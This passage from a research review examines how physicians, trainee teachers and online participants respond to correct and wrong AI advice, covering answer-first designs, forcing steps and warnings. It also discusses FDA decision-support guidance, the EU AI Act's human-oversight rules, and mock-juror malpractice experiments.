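In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found physicians far more willing to revise. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers instructed to compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both.

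Twenty-seven physicians read the AI's first opinion before answering. The other 43 used the AI for a second opinion. They first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

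| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the score of the second-opinion physicians before they saw the AI, not the score of a third randomised group. Some of their rise to 82% may therefore come from having another look at the case.

The three-point gap between using the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is unsurprising when the AI is more accurate than its users, because the advice lost through delay or resistance is mostly good.

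The trial cannot show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice, because Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or count how often physicians adopted the AI's own mistakes. The closest evidence is from the second-opinion group, whose scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. Some of those 12 declines may be commission errors, and others may be the physicians' own second thoughts. The same comparison is not possible for the first-opinion group, who gave no answer before consulting the AI.

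Cases took 688 seconds on average with the AI as second opinion and 631 seconds with it as first opinion, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew from 57 to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute or so per case is a modest delay for a difficult diagnosis but a large one for a routine alert. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for an AI study probably like AI more than their colleagues do.

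The second-opinion design had a less obvious drawback: the model anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's and the AI's diagnoses in 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had already received them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor who types "pneumonia" may thus get "pneumonia" back and take it for independent confirmation. Designers can prevent this by having the software produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, and hiding that answer until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

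The veterinary radiologists and the dermatology physicians who used CORA all answered before seeing the advice, but the physicians revised their answers far more often. Answering first evidently does not determine how much people use the advice afterwards. The radiologists had 33 decisions to reconsider for every X-ray and saw only percentages and triangles, whereas CORA's users had one question at a time and had to judge the passages it cited. How clinicians are shown the advice and asked to reconsider may matter as much as whether they answer first.

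### Steps that make people think before accepting advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision to prompt more careful thought. The 199 participants were American online workers, not clinicians. For each pictured meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

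Three versions of the system used a forcing step. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Two other versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a statement such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" when the AI was uncertain. Some participants had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient were:

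| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, people's accuracy was 49% without the AI, 8% when they saw the advice at once, and 27% with a forcing step. The forcing steps therefore reduced the loss of accuracy by nearly half, from 41 percentage points to 22, although people would still have done better without the AI.

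Total accuracy barely changed, so participants must have answered fewer questions correctly when the advice was right. A quarter of the advice was wrong, and the table implies that accuracy on the remaining questions fell from about 72% to 67%. On these rough figures, a forcing step would leave total accuracy unchanged if about a fifth of the advice were wrong (5/24), and would lower it if the software made fewer errors than that.

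The confidence statement is the closest thing to a hedge in this experiment. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the version that included it and the version with an explanation alone, while the forcing steps clearly did better than those two versions combined. This supports the idea that effort protects people better than stated doubt does, but only to a limited extent, because the statement gave a percentage and appeared with only some of the advice. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

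Participants rated the forcing steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and wanted to use it slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Across the versions, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants did best with the systems they trusted and liked least. A hospital that picks the display its doctors prefer could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

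Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing steps mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. Their results support this mostly for the harder part of the task, choosing the replacement. When the advice was wrong, only the people who enjoy thinking hard improved significantly on the complete decision, which included the replacement. On the ingredient alone, they rose from 8% to 29% right, and the other participants gained almost as much, rising from 9% to 26%.

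A question could also serve as a forcing step. Software that displays "What else could explain her fast heart rate?" before offering a diagnosis gives the doctor something to work out first. "Could this be a pulmonary embolism?" would be less effective, because it names the diagnosis and may anchor the doctor much as "possible pulmonary embolism" does. None of these experiments phrased the advice as a question, so they can't show whether doctors would answer it or click past it.

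### Trainee teachers and misleading advice

The clearest evidence that answering before seeing advice reduces commission errors comes from outside medicine. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

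One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. A second group saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. The two groups with AI each received six correct and six misleading recommendations, all written in the same professional style. The analysis covers the 218 participants who passed checks for attention and speed.

| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
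|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason, right advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, and those who saw the advice first did worse. The difference between the two AI groups hardly changed when the analysis included everyone Yan had assigned to them.

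The one-point loss when the advice was right was well within chance, but the uncertainty affects whether a designer should have clinicians answer first. By the table's figures, answering first gains 16.2 points when the advice is wrong and loses 1 point when it is right, so it is a net gain if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong (1/17.2). At the unfavourable end of Yan's confidence interval, the loss would be roughly 12 points, and about 43% of the advice would have to be wrong. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of cases, which is between these two thresholds.

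The experiment shows that changing the order can protect people from wrong advice that is fluent and plausible. The task resembles diagnosis in one respect, because participants must read a case, choose an action and justify it. Trainee teachers may also resemble junior doctors because their professional judgment is still forming. But the size of the effect does not carry over to clinicians. Practising doctors know more, work under time pressure, are responsible for what happens to the patient and use software that is wrong far less often. An expert panel also decided which answers were right, and these were not checked against pupils' progress.

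Yan's result also does not show why answering first was protective. Trainees who answered first had thought about the scenario alone, had committed themselves to an answer and had something to compare the advice with, any of which could have helped.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A general warning is the form of caution that takes the least effort, since the user reads it once and then works as usual. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested two kinds of warning in a mock diagnosis task. Students and online participants classified 60 invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each sample and mislabelled ten, all with the same mix of cells.

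In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. On the samples with wrong advice, they made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the error rate. But the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so the evidence is better for giving some information about accuracy than for framing it as an error rate. Even the difference between "20% wrong" and no information was reliable only in the later samples.

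Students who received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still made the most errors. A general warning, like a hedge on every output, does not show which answers to doubt.

The other two experiments used a general statement that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In the first, with 198 online participants, those who read the statement made errors on 17% of samples with wrong advice, while those who did not read it made errors on 30%. In a repeat with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance, and people working without AI made errors on only 4%. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16. The warning probably helps a little, but most of the harm from wrong advice remained.

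In the repeat experiment, some of the harm lasted when participants went on to classify more samples without the AI. Those who had used it without a warning made errors on 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 15% of those who had read the warning and 6% of those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute interpret the warned group's lower error rate as protection against learning the AI's bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had never used the AI.

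The warnings did not make people worse on samples where the advice was right, but this is little evidence that warnings don't cause underreliance. The task was so easy that participants could ignore the AI completely and do almost as well, whereas a doctor who ignored software more accurate than she is because of a warning would do much worse.

### Comparing the effects on commission errors

Four of these experiments measured how often people went along with wrong advice:

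| Participants and change | What counted as an error | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists answer first | Reporting an absent finding that the AI had flagged | 41% | 36% |
| Trainee teachers answer first | Copying both the wrong plan and the wrong reason | 47% | 26% |
| Online workers go through a forcing step | Choosing the ingredient the AI wrongly named | 64% | 48% |
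| Online participants read a general warning | Giving a sample the AI's wrong label | 30%, then 35% | 17%, then 32% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because matching the AI by chance was easier in some tasks than in others. A trainee teacher had sixteen combinations of plan and reason to choose from, so was unlikely to match the AI's exact combination by chance. Someone classifying a sample had only two options, so any mistake on a sample the AI had mislabelled counted as following the AI.

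Subtracting the errors people make unaided gives a fairer comparison, but only two of the experiments report the figures needed to do this. The forcing steps cut the accuracy lost to wrong advice from 41 points to 22. In the repeat experiment on warnings, the loss fell from about 31 points to 28. Part of this difference could still be due to the meal task being much harder than the tissue task.

The table cannot include softer wording, because Kim and colleagues reported agreement with right and wrong answers together, and Adam and colleagues reported odds ratios without scoring decisions as right or wrong. Everett and colleagues, whose participants were the most relevant, reported no rate for wrong advice. The only clinicians in the table are therefore the 19 veterinary radiologists, and their five-point difference is no larger than its standard error.

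## What device rules and liability law ask of the wording

Manufacturers have legal reasons to soften their software's advice, regardless of how doctors respond to it. In the United States, software that offers clinicians options can avoid regulation as a medical device more easily than software that tells them what to do. A manufacturer may also hope that wording such as "consider" leaves the doctor responsible if a patient is harmed.

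### The four criteria in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it applies the exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind manufacturers or the agency. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

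1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

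Wording matters mainly under the third criterion. The Act refers only to "recommendations", which could include "Order CT pulmonary angiography". The FDA interprets the criterion more narrowly, accepting a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". According to *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the bar on specific outputs first appeared in the September 2022 guidance.

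A specific output does not become an option when it is hedged. Ropes & Gray point out that, under the 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it stated that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. "Possible pulmonary embolism" would therefore have failed, as would "Pulmonary embolism", but an unhedged list of three tests for suspected embolism could have passed.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it uses, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should also show the clinician relevant gaps, such as missing data. Showing which part of the Wells score still depends on the doctor's opinion would help meet this recommendation, but the word "possible" would not, because it does not identify what is in doubt.

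### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. It reissued the new version on 29 January, after deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. In a webinar that March, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explained the agency's new position:

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
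| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | Can benefit from the same policy |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth criterion |
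| Automation bias | A reason for the limits in the third criterion | A consideration under the fourth criterion |

The policy in the first row, called enforcement discretion, means that the software is still legally a device but the FDA does not intend to apply the requirements. One example from Faruq and Deoras is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for the clinician to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that suggests possible diagnoses, and may name only one if the alternatives are highly improbable.

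The 2022 rule gave developers a reason to add options even when only one made sense. If every output is a list, doctors cannot tell from the format how sure the software is, much as they cannot when every answer carries a hedge. Under the new policy, developers can give one recommendation when the case is clear and several when it is not, which would make the format informative. However, developers will usually be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and overconfident software will give a single recommendation too often.

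The FDA now treats automation bias mainly as a threat to independent review. Faruq and Deoras list two considerations: how automated the software is, and whether the clinician has time to consider other information. A score that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to estimate the risk of future heart problems can therefore benefit from enforcement discretion, but not if it estimates the risk for the next 24 hours.

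### When soft wording makes no difference

The FDA's examples include several pairs in which the advice is similar but the legal result differs, or the wording differs and the result is the same:

| What the software does | Status |
|---|---|
| Recommends that the clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound, based on family history, past results and a gene test | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
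| Lists follow-up options for the clinician to consider after a mammogram, without adequately disclosing its inputs or validation data | Device (fails the fourth criterion) |
| Diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive intervals between heartbeats | Device (fails the first three) |
| Identifies a "possible heart rhythm irregularity" from the same intervals and recommends follow-up tests | Device (fails the first three) |
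| Ranks possible diagnoses for an abnormality it has analysed in an image | Device (fails the first two) |

The FDA uses "consider" in describing both devices and non-devices. The word describes what the clinician does with the options and is not prescribed as wording for the screen. The two heart-rhythm programs differ in how firmly they state their findings, but both count as devices because they analyse a pattern of heartbeats. Adding "possible" to the output of a program that analyses an electrocardiogram does not change its status as a device.

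Whether software qualifies for the exclusion can depend more on the source of its information than on the content. If a clinician has written on the tracing that the patient shows signs of atrial fibrillation, the FDA treats that report as medical information. Software that uses such a diagnosis to list treatments can qualify if the clinician can review the basis for the list.

The software could use the heart rate and surgery date of the woman with the new hip without failing the first two criteria. It might still fail the fourth, because she is short of breath and may have a clot that could kill her. The FDA classifies software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm. It would probably treat an embolism alert in an emergency department the same way, even if the alert were worded "Consider CT pulmonary angiography if the Wells score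 is above 4".

### Human oversight in the European AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

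These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which normally include medical devices.

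Article 14 does not require hedges or conditions. The duty to make output interpretable could still affect how they are worded, since doctors attach very different probabilities to "possible". A provider that uses the word would have a stronger case that it met this duty if it also defined the range of risk the word stands for.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the requirement for awareness of this bias to be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when an overseer recognises automation bias.

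A provider might try to comply by giving a general notice that the system can be wrong. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-classification experiments, most of the harm from wrong advice remained despite such a notice. Doctors who are aware of automation bias can still make commission errors, so testing their awareness would be a poor substitute for counting those errors.

### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

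A doctor is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable colleague would have. In the United States, jurors usually decide this after hearing expert witnesses. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) reports that an earlier experiment led by researchers at Brown University suggested that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether it matters when a radiologist sees the AI's result, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They gave 282 participants an invented case in which an AI system correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing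 the AI's flag, and in the other, first without the AI and then again with the flag.

Nearly 75% of participants (106 of 142) found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after the double reading. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the double-reading figure was close to that for cases without AI.

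The second reading helped the radiologist's defence but did not help the patient, since the mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers expect double reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias in theory, though it takes some extra time. But the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice then ignored nearly all of it. If a hospital adopted double reading for legal protection, its doctors could therefore become easier to defend but ignore correct advice.

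The participants judged one invented case online, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Whether following the software protects the doctor

Other experiments varied whether the doctor followed the advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a treatment decision harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In German courts, judge-appointed medical experts strongly influence the verdict.

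The case concerned a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages, arranged by the dose the patient received, were:

| | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
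|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. All four averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to regard even the lowest-rated decision as reasonable. German physicians also rated accepting a standard-dose recommendation (6.03) above rejecting one (5.31).

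These results suggest that doctors have a legal incentive to follow the software, especially when it recommends standard care. A doctor worried about a lawsuit may accept advice she doubts, which would add to overreliance however the advice is worded.

### Hedging as legal protection

Neither Tacconelli and colleagues nor Bernstein and colleagues varied how firmly the AI's advice was worded, so their experiments cannot show whether a hedge shifts blame. If the software prints "possible brain bleed" and the radiologist disagrees, jurors might excuse her because the software's finding was only tentative. They might equally decide that any mention of a bleed obliged her to look again before the patient received a dangerous drug.

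The closest evidence favours the first possibility. Bernstein and colleagues report that, in the earlier experiment, giving mock jurors the AI's error rate could reduce how culpable they thought the radiologist was. Like an error rate, a hedge indicates that the software may be wrong. But a hedge such as "possible" is vaguer, and the doctor saw it before she decided, whereas a lawyer can present an error rate at trial.

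A manufacturer whose software said only "consider" could try to limit its liability by arguing that the decision was the doctor's. The experiments don't test that argument, because participants judged the doctor and not the company.

A better experiment would vary the AI's wording, include cases where the AI is wrong, and ask about both the doctor and the manufacturer. To detect a fall in findings of breach from 75% to 65%, it would need about 325 participants per wording, more than twice as many as Bernstein and colleagues had in each group.

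### Rewarding the form of advice or its effect

One objection to the third criterion is that it favors an advisory format without evidence that the format protects patients. A developer can turn one recommendation into a list of three without showing that doctors then catch more of the software's mistakes. The FDA reasons that people are more likely to accept a single output without weighing other information, citing a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support. Adam and colleagues found that clinicians followed a biased model less when it flagged a risk than when it gave instructions, but they did not compare a single recommendation with a list.

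The fourth criterion has a similar gap, because it doesn't require evidence of how often clinicians using the software reject wrong advice or accept right advice. The FDA recommends that developers describe studies validating the algorithm, but these may measure only how often the software is right.

There is still a good case for letting clinicians judge some software for themselves. A doctor who reads a list of guideline treatments can check the guideline and examine the patient, much as she would after consulting a textbook. Requiring a trial with nearly two hundred clinicians for every such list would delay useful tools and might discourage developers from making them. The exclusion leaves the hospital and the doctor to decide whether to trust the software, because it doesn't certify that the software is safe.

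The rules on images, signals and urgent decisions fit this reasoning better than the preference for lists, because they concern whether a clinician can realistically check the advice. The CORA study suggested that seeing the sources can help a doctor reject a wrong answer, but that sources that seem to support the answer can make it more convincing.

The 2026 guidance puts more weight on whether clinicians can check the advice and less on whether it comes as a list. It also allows more definite recommendations to reach doctors without FDA review. A hospital buying such software would need to ask the developer how clinicians respond when its advice is wrong, or test this itself.
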